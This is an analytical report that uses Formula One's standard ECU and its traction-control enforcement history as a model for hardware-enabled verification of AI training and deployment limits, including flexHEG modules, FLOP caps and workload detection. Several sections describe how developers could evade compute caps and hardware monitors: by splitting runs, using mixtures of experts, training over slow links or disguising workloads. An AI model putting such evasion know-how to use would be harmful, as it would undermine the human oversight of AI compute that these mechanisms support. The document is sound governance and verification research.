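# Formula One's 2008 standard-ECU rule as a model for sealed hardware limits on AI training and deployment

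## The 2008 rule and the AI problem it is compared with

In 2008 the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs world motorsport, required every Formula One car to use the same computer, called the standard electronic control unit, or standard ECU. One supplier built it to the FIA's specification, and teams could load only software that the FIA had approved. The standard ECU gave the FIA a way to enforce a ban on traction control, which stops a car's driven wheels from spinning when the driver applies too much power. An earlier ban, in force from 1994, had ended in 2001 because the FIA could not be sure that teams were obeying it. The standard ECU is still in use, and the FIA (2022) named McLaren Applied as its sole supplier for the 2026 to 2030 seasons.

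People who work on AI governance face a similar problem. Governments may want to limit how companies or other governments train and use the most capable AI models, and they would then need a way to check compliance. Several proposals put the check in or around the specialised chips that do the computing. Formula One is much smaller in scale, but its regulator has already tried to police teams' software, failed, and replaced the teams' computers with one it chose.

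### The control unit and the traction control loop

An ECU reads sensors and sends commands to actuators, the devices that move valves, throttles and clutches. In a Formula One car it controls the engine, clutch, gearbox and differential (the gearing that shares turning force, or torque, between the two driven wheels). Microsoft (2006), which helped to develop the standard unit, expected more than 100 sensors on each car to produce between 100 and 500 kilobytes of data a second. Software turns the position of the accelerator pedal into throttle, ignition and fuel settings, so whoever writes the software can make the engine do something other than what the driver asked for.

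Traction control exploits that. A tyre pushes a car forward best when it turns slightly faster than the road passes under it. With too much torque, the tyre spins, and the car accelerates less and may slide. Engineers express the excess speed as a slip ratio, which is the tyre's surface speed minus the car's speed, divided by the car's speed. If the rear tyres are running at 110 km/h while the car travels at 100 km/h, the slip ratio is 10 per cent.

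Peter Wright's *All change!* (2001) describes how the traction-control loop works. Sensors measure the speed of all four wheels, and the ECU uses these speeds to calculate the slip ratio of the driven wheels. When the ratio is above the target, the ECU cuts engine power by closing the throttle or changing another setting, such as ignition or fuel. It keeps measuring and correcting until the slip settles at the target, however hard the driver presses the accelerator.

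The engine needs a processor and actuators to run, and most of the sensors that traction control uses have other purposes too, so it can be added with code alone. This made it much harder to police than, for example, powered brakes. Wright pointed out that an inspector can check for those by looking for an actuator with a wire or hose leading to it.

### Why the first ban failed

In mid-1993 the FIA announced that it would ban nearly all electronic driver aids. *Re-writing the F1 rulebook*, an article on Formula One's website, says the ban was meant to curb spending and answer critics who thought drivers were becoming less important.

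The ban's first serious test came at the San Marino Grand Prix at Imola on 1 May 1994. The FIA asked the teams that finished in the top three for their circuit diagrams and human-readable source code, and hired LDRA, a company that analyses safety-critical software such as that in aircraft, to study them. One team complied in full. Benetton, whose driver Michael Schumacher had won the race, replied that it could not release its code for commercial reasons and offered a demonstration instead. It then cancelled the tests planned for 28 June after discussions with Ford, its engine partner, about non-disclosure agreements. The demonstration took place on 6 July, but LDRA still had questions that it could resolve only with the source code. LDRA gained full access to the code on 19 July, eleven weeks after the race, at Benetton's factory and on Benetton's terms. This chronology comes from a report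 by Charlie Whiting, the FIA's technical delegate for Formula One, which the FIA (1994) released at the end of that month.

The code contained a feature called launch control. Once it was armed, the driver could begin a race start with a single action, and the software would operate the clutch, gears, engine speed and traction control. Benetton told the investigators that it used the feature only in testing, and that nobody could switch it on without recompiling the source code (rebuilding the program). LDRA found that anyone with a laptop could in fact enable it in seconds by connecting to the gearbox control unit. The laptop menu showed ten options, but an operator could turn the feature on by scrolling past them to an invisible option 13. The driver then had to make a sequence of gear-paddle movements with a particular gear selected and both pedals in set positions. Benetton said this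 procedure was meant to avoid switching the system on by accident, but Whiting heard no satisfactory explanation for the hidden menu entry.

The FIA could therefore prove that the car had the forbidden capability and that the menu hid it, but not that anyone had used it. Whiting wrote that he was "not satisfied" that Schumacher's car had complied throughout the event, while LDRA thought the best evidence was that Benetton had not used launch control at Imola. The World Motor Sport Council, which decided the case on the FIA's behalf, based its decision on the evidence of use. According to the ruling that the FIA (1994) published on 26 July, all three teams' computer systems contained a facility capable of breaching the regulations, but the Council let the race result stand. It fined Benetton and McLaren $100,000 each for failing to hand over their source code immediately.

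Whiting asked whether the team had shown that it complied, while the Council asked whether anyone had shown that it cheated. When a mechanic can switch software on in seconds, and presumably off as quickly, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

The FIA moved that burden to the teams at once. In a note to all teams dated 27 July, which the FIA (1994) also made public, Whiting told them to declare any feature that might break the rules, even one they had disabled, and to remove all such features after the Belgian Grand Prix. If inspectors found one at the Italian Grand Prix or later, the FIA would assume it was there to be used. The note also set out the software checks that the FIA used from then on to try to enforce the ban.

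A presumption of guilt helps only when the inspector can find the feature and recognise it. By Wright's account, FIA inspectors and the teams' own engineers spent thousands of hours over seven years checking control code line by line, and the rumours of cheating never stopped. It was hard to decide what counted as cheating, partly because teams could legitimately write code to make an engine more "driveable". For example, code that smoothed the engine's torque so that it did not gain speed too quickly in the low gears also reduced wheelspin. The code could estimate slip well without measuring it directly, by comparing the engine's acceleration with the car's and adjusting for the gear, and a team could take the readings from places where it had a legal reason to measure. Rev limiters, pit-lane speed limiters and anti-stall functions offered further opportunities for such code. The inspectors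 saw all this code and had to rule on it, and some teams came to believe that their rivals had been allowed more than they had.

A more serious problem than the unclear definition ended the inspections. In 2000 the FIA received evidence of techniques, already present in Formula One, that could disguise the true function of control code or destroy the code after use. If a team could do this, even a perfect reading of the code it submitted would not show what had run during the race.

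The FIA responded by severely restricting what engine software could do. Mario Illien, whose firm Ilmor built the Mercedes racing engines, likened the result to fuelling an engine through "an extremely expensive carburetor". The teams' technical directors then agreed among themselves to do the opposite, freeing the engine and gearbox electronics while banning control systems on the suspension, brakes and steering. Ferrari and three teams with links to it voted against the plan in December 2000, but a revised version was adopted, and traction control became legal from the Spanish Grand Prix in April 2001.

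Autosport's *Traction Control Clears Final Hurdle* quotes Max Mosley, then president of the FIA, as saying of the traction control ban that "it was impossible to be certain that teams were respecting the rules". It also reports a claim that one or two teams had broken them in some races in 2000. *Formula One technology* (2001), from the American engineering society SAE, gives the same reason for lifting the ban. The team owner Frank Williams gave it too, and said in Autosport's *Williams Hopes FIA can Police Traction Control Ban* that the teams had not been desperate to have the system back.

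By January 2003 Mosley was giving a different account. In Autosport's *F1 shake-up*, Mosley said of the charge that the FIA could not police traction control, "We never believed that." Mosley argued that the teams could not have been running their systems in secret before they became legal, because the systems did not work when they were first allowed. This argument is weak because poor systems at most teams in 2001 are compatible with one or two teams cheating in 2000, which is what Mosley had alleged. Mosley was also trying to bring the ban back by 2003.

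### From a cancelled plan to a common unit

In the same interview, Mosley explained the reasoning behind the standard ECU. The teams had accepted a rule that they must be able to show compliance by physical inspection alone. Nobody can confirm the absence of traction control by looking at an ECU that a team designed itself, so the sport needed "something like a standard ECU".

The FIA dropped its first attempt within weeks. At a meeting with the teams' technical directors, their electronics specialists and some independent experts, it accepted that its inspectors could use newer technology and extra sensors to check that cars had no traction control. Autosport's *FIA compromises on F1 'driver-aids'* reported that the FIA had cancelled the standard unit and would let teams keep traction control until the middle of the 2003 season, but they kept it until the end of 2007.

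The standard ECU returned in the rules for 2008, which the FIA published in late 2005. The accompanying statement, *2008 technical regulations*, lists three purposes for the unit: cutting costs, eliminating driver aids such as traction control, and letting the FIA check engine use and testing mileage. The whole package focused on cost, because the FIA wanted an independent team with about $100 million a year to be able to race against manufacturers prepared to spend more than $300 million. The FIA therefore presented the ECU as a way to save money as well as enforce the rules, which may have made the enforcement easier to accept.

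The FIA set a deadline of 31 March 2006 for expressions of interest. Its invitation, printed in Autosport's *FIA seeking supplier for standard ECU*, asked for a complete system: control of the engine, gearbox, clutch and differential, steering-wheel electronics, data logging, telemetry and a list of approved sensors and actuators. Formal bids were due by 23 June, according to *FIA opens tender process for standard ECU* (2006). On 5 July the World Motor Sport Council chose a bidder listed in *World Motorsport Council decisions* (2006) as "Microsoft MES". MES was McLaren Electronic Systems, a sister company of one of the competing teams. Neither partner commented on the win for three months, according to Autosport's *McLaren, Microsoft confirm ECU supply*.

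The contract covered the 2008, 2009 and 2010 seasons. According to McLaren's account in F1Technical's *McLaren preview standard ECU*, the teams received a specification in September 2006 and the first units on 9 March 2007. All the teams ran the unit in a test at Barcelona that November, over 16,000 kilometres without a failure. It went into service at the start of the 2008 season without traction control or launch control.

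### What Articles 8.2 and 9.3 require

The FIA's *2008 Formula One Technical Regulations* (2008) ban traction control in Article 9.3 and put most of the means of enforcing the ban in a separate article. Article 9.3 forbids any system or device "capable of preventing the driven wheels from spinning under power", or of compensating when the driver demands too much throttle. It also forbids devices that only alert the driver when wheelspin begins.

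Article 8.2 deals with the control electronics. In close paraphrase, its main requirements are these:

- An ECU must control all components of the engine and gearbox, including the clutch, the differential and the associated actuators. A supplier designated by the FIA must manufacture it, to a specification that the FIA determines.
- Teams may use the ECU only with FIA-approved software. They may connect it to the wiring loom, sensors and actuators only in the manner that the FIA specifies.
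- The FIA specifies and homologates every control sensor, actuator and monitoring sensor. Homologation is formal approval of a part's design before anyone may use it.
- Every component of the control system must carry a seal and a unique identity, which allows tracking through its whole life. Teams may not take components apart or modify them, and the seals and identifiers must stay intact and legible.

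Article 9.3 of the 2008 rules uses the word "capable", which makes the capability itself a breach. In 1994 the Council had found a capability in three cars but let the results stand because nobody could show that it had been used. But a ban on capability makes little sense while each team supplies its own programmable ECU, since almost any such computer could run traction control if somebody loaded different code. Article 8.2 removes the team's computer from the chain between pedal and wheels. It also let inspectors check by eye that a car had the right box, with its seal unbroken, wired in the prescribed way. They still had to check the software, but the FIA had now approved that software for a known machine.

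### Training, deployment and the chips underneath

Today's widely used AI models consist largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Developers train a model by repeatedly running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its results. Deployment means running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Both training and deployment rely on AI chips, which are processors built for the large matrix calculations involved. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

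Regulators could in principle examine the model itself, as the FIA's inspectors examined code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* rejects this as a basis for verification today, because techniques for understanding the inside of a model are not yet good enough to prove its properties to another party. It finds computing power, or "compute", more promising. The most advanced models need a lot of it, and the large data centres that supply it are hard to hide. Governments can count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chip production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

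Existing rules make little use of this so far. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the EU's threshold, a US reporting order revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements. All three relied on developers' own compute figures, and none included an independent technical way to check them. The FIA was in a similar position in the spring of 1994, when it depended on Benetton's account of its own software.

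Researchers borrow two terms from computer security for the parties to such a check. The prover runs the hardware and claims to follow the rules, and the verifier tests the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier a government body or a third party. It covers only large-scale activity, defined as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. A rule might require a developer to test how much a new model helps people seeking weapons of mass destruction, and to delay wide deployment until it has dealt with any unmanageable risk.

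The verifier then has to establish that the prover described its declared computing accurately and that this computing complied. It must also establish that there was no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The FIA hardly had to consider hidden hardware when it policed races, because a car had to be at the circuit to win.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around AI chips that reports on their use or restricts it. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, recommends requiring new chips to prove their location securely in order to function. Other designs would count a chip's operations or, as in the flexHEG proposal, place a sealed module beside the chip to check its work. The standard ECU was similar in that it both recorded what the car did and limited what the team could make it do.

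Work outside AI governance has already presented the FIA as a model regulator, including Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026). The Barrister Group's *AI and Formula One* treats the sport as a model for AI regulation in general. No published work on AI governance appears to compare hardware limits on AI with the standard ECU, so the comparison is this report's own.

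Experts disagree about how soon such mechanisms could work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to install purpose-built verification hardware and set up a data centre that both sides trust. Ansari is more cautious, and finds that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

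McLaren and Microsoft took sixteen months from winning the contract to having a unit running in every team's car. Their hardware was a lightly modified version of a box that McLaren had already been supplying to other teams for a couple of years, a head start that AI verification lacks.

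## Writing a rule that hardware can enforce

Article 9.3 of the 2008 rules bans an effect, the prevention of wheelspin. No computer can check a program against that sentence to determine whether to run it. The FIA had to restate the ban in terms the standard ECU could act on, and anyone who wants an AI chip to enforce a rule has to do the same.

### From wheelspin to approved software

The FIA's *Technical Specifications* for the unit it planned to introduce in 2023 exclude all "strategies considered as driver aids". A strategy is a piece of control logic. The specifications list seven: traction control, braking control, launch control, automatic clutch operation, automated gearshifts, gear pre-selection and the sequencing of several gearshifts. The FIA left the list open, so the exclusion can also cover other logic that does the driver's work.

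The FIA relies on people to find the strategy in the code. The unit runs only the software versions that the FIA has approved, so it only has to recognise an approved program, which is easier than determining what a program does.

The unit also limits the data an approved program can read. Teams and engine manufacturers still write some of their own control programs, and the FIA decides which signals each program may read and how often. If a program requests a signal that is not on its list, the unit does not run the program at all. Programs that only process data for later analysis may read every signal, because they can send their results only to the data logger.

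A program without access to wheel speeds cannot measure slip directly, but it might estimate slip from other readings, as teams' code could in the 1990s. The FIA therefore has to consider combinations of signals as well as single ones.

### From superintelligence to a number of operations

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards more capable AI, also limits something measurable in place of the effect it aims to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no chip can measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained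 model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so the draft limits the total FLOP in a training run.

| Training run | Treatment in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

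The main prohibition starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the prohibition's threshold by mid-2025. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The draft also contains a presumption of guilt, much like the FIA's in July 1994. Anyone who develops AI without authorisation and breaks the limits is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. The verifier has to prove the size of the run, but not its purpose.

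FLOP is a less accurate proxy for the effect a rule is meant to ban than the FIA's list of strategies. A traction control loop stops wheelspin by itself, but a very large training run may produce a harmless weather model, and a smaller one may produce something dangerous if its developers know a better method. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) defends compute thresholds as objective and as a way to intervene before dangerous abilities appear. It rejects memory speed and the capacity of the links between chips as too complex and variable to be the main trigger.

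### Counting to 10^24

The draft measures hardware in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a real training run are slower because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If each achieves 40 per cent of its top speed, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day (0.4 × 990 × 10^12 × 86,400 seconds), and a thousand perform 3.4 × 10^22. A thousand H100s would therefore pass the draft's monitoring threshold in about seven hours and reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

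A data centre with 100,000 chips working as efficiently would reach 10^24 operations in seven hours. Monthly inspections would come far too late, so a cap at this level needs continuous measurement or a device that stops the run automatically.

The draft also bars groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s from operating outside monitored facilities. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer cannot reduce the official count by using lower precision.

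Each chip in the 29-day run contributes only 10^21 FLOP, the same total a chip would show after a month of answering users' questions at the same load. To enforce a cap, a device has to track which operations, on which chips, went into the same model.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a way to do this with flexHEG, the sealed module beside the chip. It works in four steps:

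1. The chip powers down for long enough to lose its stored data, and the module starts a new session with its count at zero.
2. The module counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the module attaches its whole log, which has a separate entry for every chip that has contributed.
4. The receiving module copies any new entries into its own log. Where it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher figure.

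The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate entries, it records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, a small addition to the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

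### How splitting and better algorithms weaken the cap

The log covers only work done on chips with modules, so data from outside is a weak point. A developer could halt a run just below the cap and later present the half-trained model as input to a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for incoming data or having the system delay it. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP and each restart took three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to accumulate 10^27. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder a developer who splits one run into parallel pieces.

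A developer can also split the system itself into a "mixture of experts", several neural networks that each handle the inputs they are best at. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that if the experts hardly communicate, a module cannot easily detect that the network on its chip is part of a larger system. They expect smaller experts to perform worse, which would limit the gain from splitting. They suggest setting the caps lower to allow for this, and having regulators look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

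Ansari reports four further loopholes in compute thresholds. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model, enlarge a model after training it below the limit, or use more computing power when the model runs. MIRI's lower limit for existing models addresses fine-tuning. The flexHEG log should reveal transfer and enlargement if the earlier work also took place on chips with modules, because it keeps a record of that work. No cap on training covers extra computing in deployment. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do serious harm or automate AI research just by running, governments would have to control deployment as well.

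Better algorithms do more lasting damage to the cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as a 10^24 run did at the start, and the draft would leave unmonitored a level of ability it had once prohibited. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

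The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training. It also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the Executive Council must approve the change. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead watch for models that reach a set level of performance with less computing than before, and lower the threshold accordingly. The FIA has never had this problem with traction control. The list of driver aids may need additions, but a control loop that stopped wheelspin in 1994 would still stop it today and still falls under the same ban.

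### Rules about links, licences, functions and deployment

A limit on how many chips may work together requires less interpretation than a FLOP cap. The module has to identify the chips it exchanges data with and measure how much data passes between that group and the outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from a deployed model, but not the gradients, the weight corrections that chips exchange during training.

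This is the closest AI proposal to the FIA's control over signals. Both withhold something that the banned activity needs and the permitted one does not, so the device does not have to recognise which activity is running. But 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would still reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about 228 days. Developers are also learning to train over slow links, and Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without restricting other large-scale computing.

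Under other proposals, a device would not run, or would not run large jobs, without a valid cryptographic licence from an authority. To enforce a general licence, the device needs only a reliable clock and a way to check the authority's signature. Petrie and colleagues argue that the licence must expire unless the authority renews it, because an owner who controls what reaches the chip could block an order to stop.

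Limiting chips to a particular approved training run is harder to enforce, because the device must also confirm that the chips are doing the approved work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare the operations in a run, either in advance or as they go, and that the module recompute a random sample to see whether the results match. If each chip produced 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, so the modules would have to share the checking. A declaration made in advance also cannot fully describe a program whose sequence of operations depends on its data, as in many mixture-of-experts models.

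The design most like the standard ECU is a chip that developers can use only through a fixed set of approved functions. Firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) would enforce this restriction, and the device would check each request and its settings. For instance, if the function that starts a training run requires the number of layers, checking a limit on model size becomes trivial. Petrie and Aarne expect this to make checks more robust and avoid false alarms, but developers would have to change how they work. They also warn that adapting existing software could introduce vulnerabilities, because it wasn't designed to resist its own users.

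A rule on deployment has to keep applying to the model after training. The module would encrypt a finished model's weights so that only specific approved devices could decrypt them, and those devices would run the model only with specified safeguards in place, such as a filter against misuse. The devices would need to verify which model they had received, how much computing went into it and whether the safeguard was running. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the device cannot determine who ultimately benefits from the work. The presence of a filter also would not prove that it was effective.

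### The same arithmetic for permitted and banned work

A traction control loop has a recognisable structure, so an inspector who understood the code knew what to look for, even though teams could disguise it. Training a prohibited AI model has no comparable part that distinguishes it from permitted training.

When a deployed model answers a question, the chip multiplies the input by one layer of weights after another, a process called a forward pass. Training uses the same forward pass, then a backward pass that calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and then an update to the weights. The backward pass is also mostly matrix multiplication. A lawful training run of 10^23 FLOP and a prohibited one of 10^25 may use the same operations, but the prohibited run uses a hundred times as many.

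Training does differ from deployment in its overall pattern. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari note that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, and therefore more energy. They trained a classifier on readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw and memory use. It was right about 98 per cent of the time overall, but much less often on the hardest disguised workloads. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used measurements of electric current to distinguish training, deployment and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The weight update made training especially easy to recognise.

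These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would probably be difficult to identify workloads from power use if a determined state was trying to disguise them. But the classifier can detect only whether a chip is being used for training. MIRI's draft allows training up to 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier would still have to work out which runs belonged together and add up their operations.

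Nvidia has already sold a chip that was supposed to recognise one kind of work and slow it down. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for its graphics cards, Nvidia announced that it would limit mining on the new RTX 3060 and sell separate chips to miners (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the card's driver, the software that lets a computer operate it, checked for specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm. When it found them, it cut mining efficiency by about half.

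The limiter had problems almost at once. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that the card still mined other currencies at full power because the limiter recognised only Ethereum. In March, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia told TechRadar that it had included internal development code by accident (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*), and it withdrew the driver.

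Ethereum mining should have been easy to detect, because the algorithm was public and miners earned nothing unless they produced exactly the results the network expected. AI developers can change the order, size and precision of their calculations and still end up with a useful model, so prohibited training would be harder for a chip to detect by its known signs than mining was for Nvidia's chips.

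### Lists of what is permitted and what is banned

Nvidia's limiter used a list of banned functions that had only one entry, and everything else ran at full speed. Such a list interferes little with legitimate users, but it misses whatever its writers did not think of. A list of permitted functions instead blocks harmless work that nobody has approved yet. The FIA uses both kinds of list. The people who approve software reject anything that provides a driver aid on the FIA's banned list, and the ECU runs only the software they have approved.

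Recent evidence favours permitted lists for AI chips too. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector using only recordings of a chip in its two declared states, idle or running a finished model. Although the recordings included no prohibited training, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained it, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

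Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on examples of both AI training and permitted work, and it did worse on some disguises that were not in those examples. The two experiments used different sensors and workloads, so their results do not directly compare the two kinds of list. Kimpson's approach also depends on a complete and honest record of permitted work, and a busy data centre would have far more to record than one chip in two permitted states.

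The list has to name whole programs, models or training methods. A list of permitted mathematical operations would be short, since AI chips perform relatively few kinds, but it would not stop prohibited training, which needs the same operations. MIRI's draft uses a list of approved techniques for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors must confirm that the code uses no others. As in Formula One, people would judge the code before the machine ran it.

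The FIA's permitted list is manageable because every car's computer does much the same job. The FIA asked for a unit that could run at least ten programs, divided among the FIA, the supplier, the team and the engine manufacturer. AI developers, by contrast, write new code all the time, and much of their research consists of trying methods that nobody has approved.

Deployment suits a permitted list better, because many chips run the same few models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models and other common programs as safe. Most chips could then run these without a licence, and only people developing something new would need one.

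In this design, these approvals would belong to a basic set of rights that no authority could later withdraw, which protects owners from arbitrary shutdowns. But an approved model would also stay approved even if somebody found a dangerous use for it years later. The FIA, by contrast, can revise its list of permitted signals before every race.

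## Building, certifying and sealing the unit

A list of approved programs offers little protection if a team can alter the computer that enforces it or feed that computer false readings. The FIA therefore controls how the supplier builds the standard ECU, what teams may connect to it and who may open it. Hardware limits on AI chips would need similar protection, but against owners who might keep the chips uninspected for years.

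### One build, with a record for every box

In its specification for the unit planned for 2023, the FIA allowed the supplier only one hardware build for the whole contract. If all the units are physically identical, an inspector can treat any difference between two of them as a sign of tampering. Each unit would still be sealed and tracked for life, as under the 2008 rules, and would have a serial number marked on the outside. The FIA would also receive a boxed ECU with its own power supply, which it could take to races to test configurations and help with investigations.

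The FIA asked bidders to propose protection against tampering for every unit, "preferably without requiring sticker seals". One option it gave them was to design the unit so that nobody could replace the boot code, the first program the unit runs, without opening the case and breaking the seal.

### Homologating sensors and actuators

A team could also cheat through the sensors. Suppose an accelerator-pedal sensor contained a small processor that could estimate wheelspin. When the wheels spun, it could report less pedal than the driver was applying, and the ECU would reduce the torque. The car would then have traction control even though the ECU was running only approved software.

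Homologation is meant to prevent this. Under the procedure in an appendix to the 2012 technical regulations, the FIA asks the team or supplier for a detailed specification and a working sample. A sensor's specification includes its accuracy, response time and drift with temperature, and a circuit diagram of any built-in electronics. Applicants must justify omitting anything the FIA specifically requests. The FIA then checks the part against the regulations, issues a certificate and keeps the sample for comparison. It concentrates on electrical behaviour, so a part with a different connector or mounting may not need separate approval.

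| Category | Parts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| a | Sensors for the driver's inputs; control sensors and actuators that contain semiconductors | List published to all teams; FIA keeps a sample; teams may inspect the part under supervision |
| b | Control sensors and actuators without semiconductors; sensors that protect the engine and gearbox or inform the driver | Private list; FIA keeps a sample |
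| c | Sensors used only for monitoring, logging or testing | Private list |

The FIA probably singles out semiconductors because a part that contains them may be able to process a signal as well as pass it on. Rival teams can see category a parts, and their engineers know what a trick would look like and have a strong incentive to report one. As an exception, the FIA could treat parts that had already raced in 2007 as category b, so that teams didn't have to show them to competitors.

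### Isolating the teams' own electronics

Teams also fit their own data loggers and other electronics. The FIA seals and identifies every unit that contains a programmable device, and teams must present these units for inspection on request. On some units, the sticker covers the reprogramming hatch.

The 2012 appendix also covers wiring. Some sensors give a different reading when their supply voltage changes, so a team's device on the same supply could shift a control sensor's reading without exchanging any data with it. Teams therefore have to isolate control sensors and actuators electrically from sensors used only for logging. With one exception, the two groups may not share a regulated power supply. If a change in voltage could alter the output of a sensor whose readings go to the FIA's own recorder, the team has to tell the FIA so that it can log the voltage too.

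### A supplier from a rival's group

The teams still had to rely on the company that built the ECU. The FIA had excluded the supplier's sister company, the McLaren racing team, from the 2007 constructors' championship after confidential Ferrari information reached the team's staff. In January 2008 Jean Todt, who then ran Ferrari, said his team would have preferred a different manufacturer. Pitpass' *New ECU favours McLaren, says Todt* (2008) reports that Todt expected McLaren to have an advantage, at least at the start of the season. He also accepted that McLaren and Microsoft had made the cheapest proposal.

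Todt complained about a head start, which would shrink as other teams learned to use the unit. A hidden function that favoured McLaren would have been more serious and might have lasted for years. The season's results do not show whether McLaren had an advantage, since Ferrari won the constructors' championship and McLaren's Lewis Hamilton won the drivers' title by a single point.

The supplier, now called Motion Applied, replies that it and McLaren Racing were always run as separate companies, that it had supplied complete control systems to Formula One since 1993, and that many teams already trusted it. But separate management is hard for a rival to check, and the FIA's control over the specification and the software was a better safeguard. Under the 2020 specification, the supplier would also have to hand over the source code of each new version of the FIA's compliance program before releasing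 it.

Todt was president of the FIA from 2009 to 2021, and McLaren remained the sole supplier throughout. For the 2026 to 2030 contract, the FIA planned to show the bids to the teams and engine manufacturers and let them question the bidders, according to *FIA launches tender for 2026 standard F1 ECU contract* (Cooper, 2022). In November 2022, the FIA chose the same supplier, which had by then left the McLaren group.

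The FIA had tried to make it easier to change supplier. Under its 2020 specification, the FIA would own the standard control software written under the new contract, and an agreement with McLaren would have let a successor copy and adapt the existing models. But the successor would have had to license McLaren's software libraries and development tools at the normal commercial rate. An AI verifier that wanted to be able to change supplier would need to secure rights to the tools as well as the design, preferably before signing the first contract.

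### The parts of a flexHEG

In the full flexHEG design, the seal encloses the AI chip, its memory and the module that checks them. Petrie and colleagues call this module the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that reads the data and instructions going to and from the chip, applies the agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. It could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit without revealing the exact total or anything about the model.

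The guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and enough computing power to repeat some of the chip's work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 processing units, so a guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power to recheck everything one unit does. Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processor to be much easier for outsiders to audit than an AI chip, because it can be smaller and simpler. Its maker could also publish the design without revealing the chipmaker's secrets.

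The secure enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a rack or a whole data centre. One version has a conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which a sensor can detect within milliseconds. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off. In another version, the device derives its secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so damage to the wall destroys the key. That version needs no battery, but it can take seconds to generate the key, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

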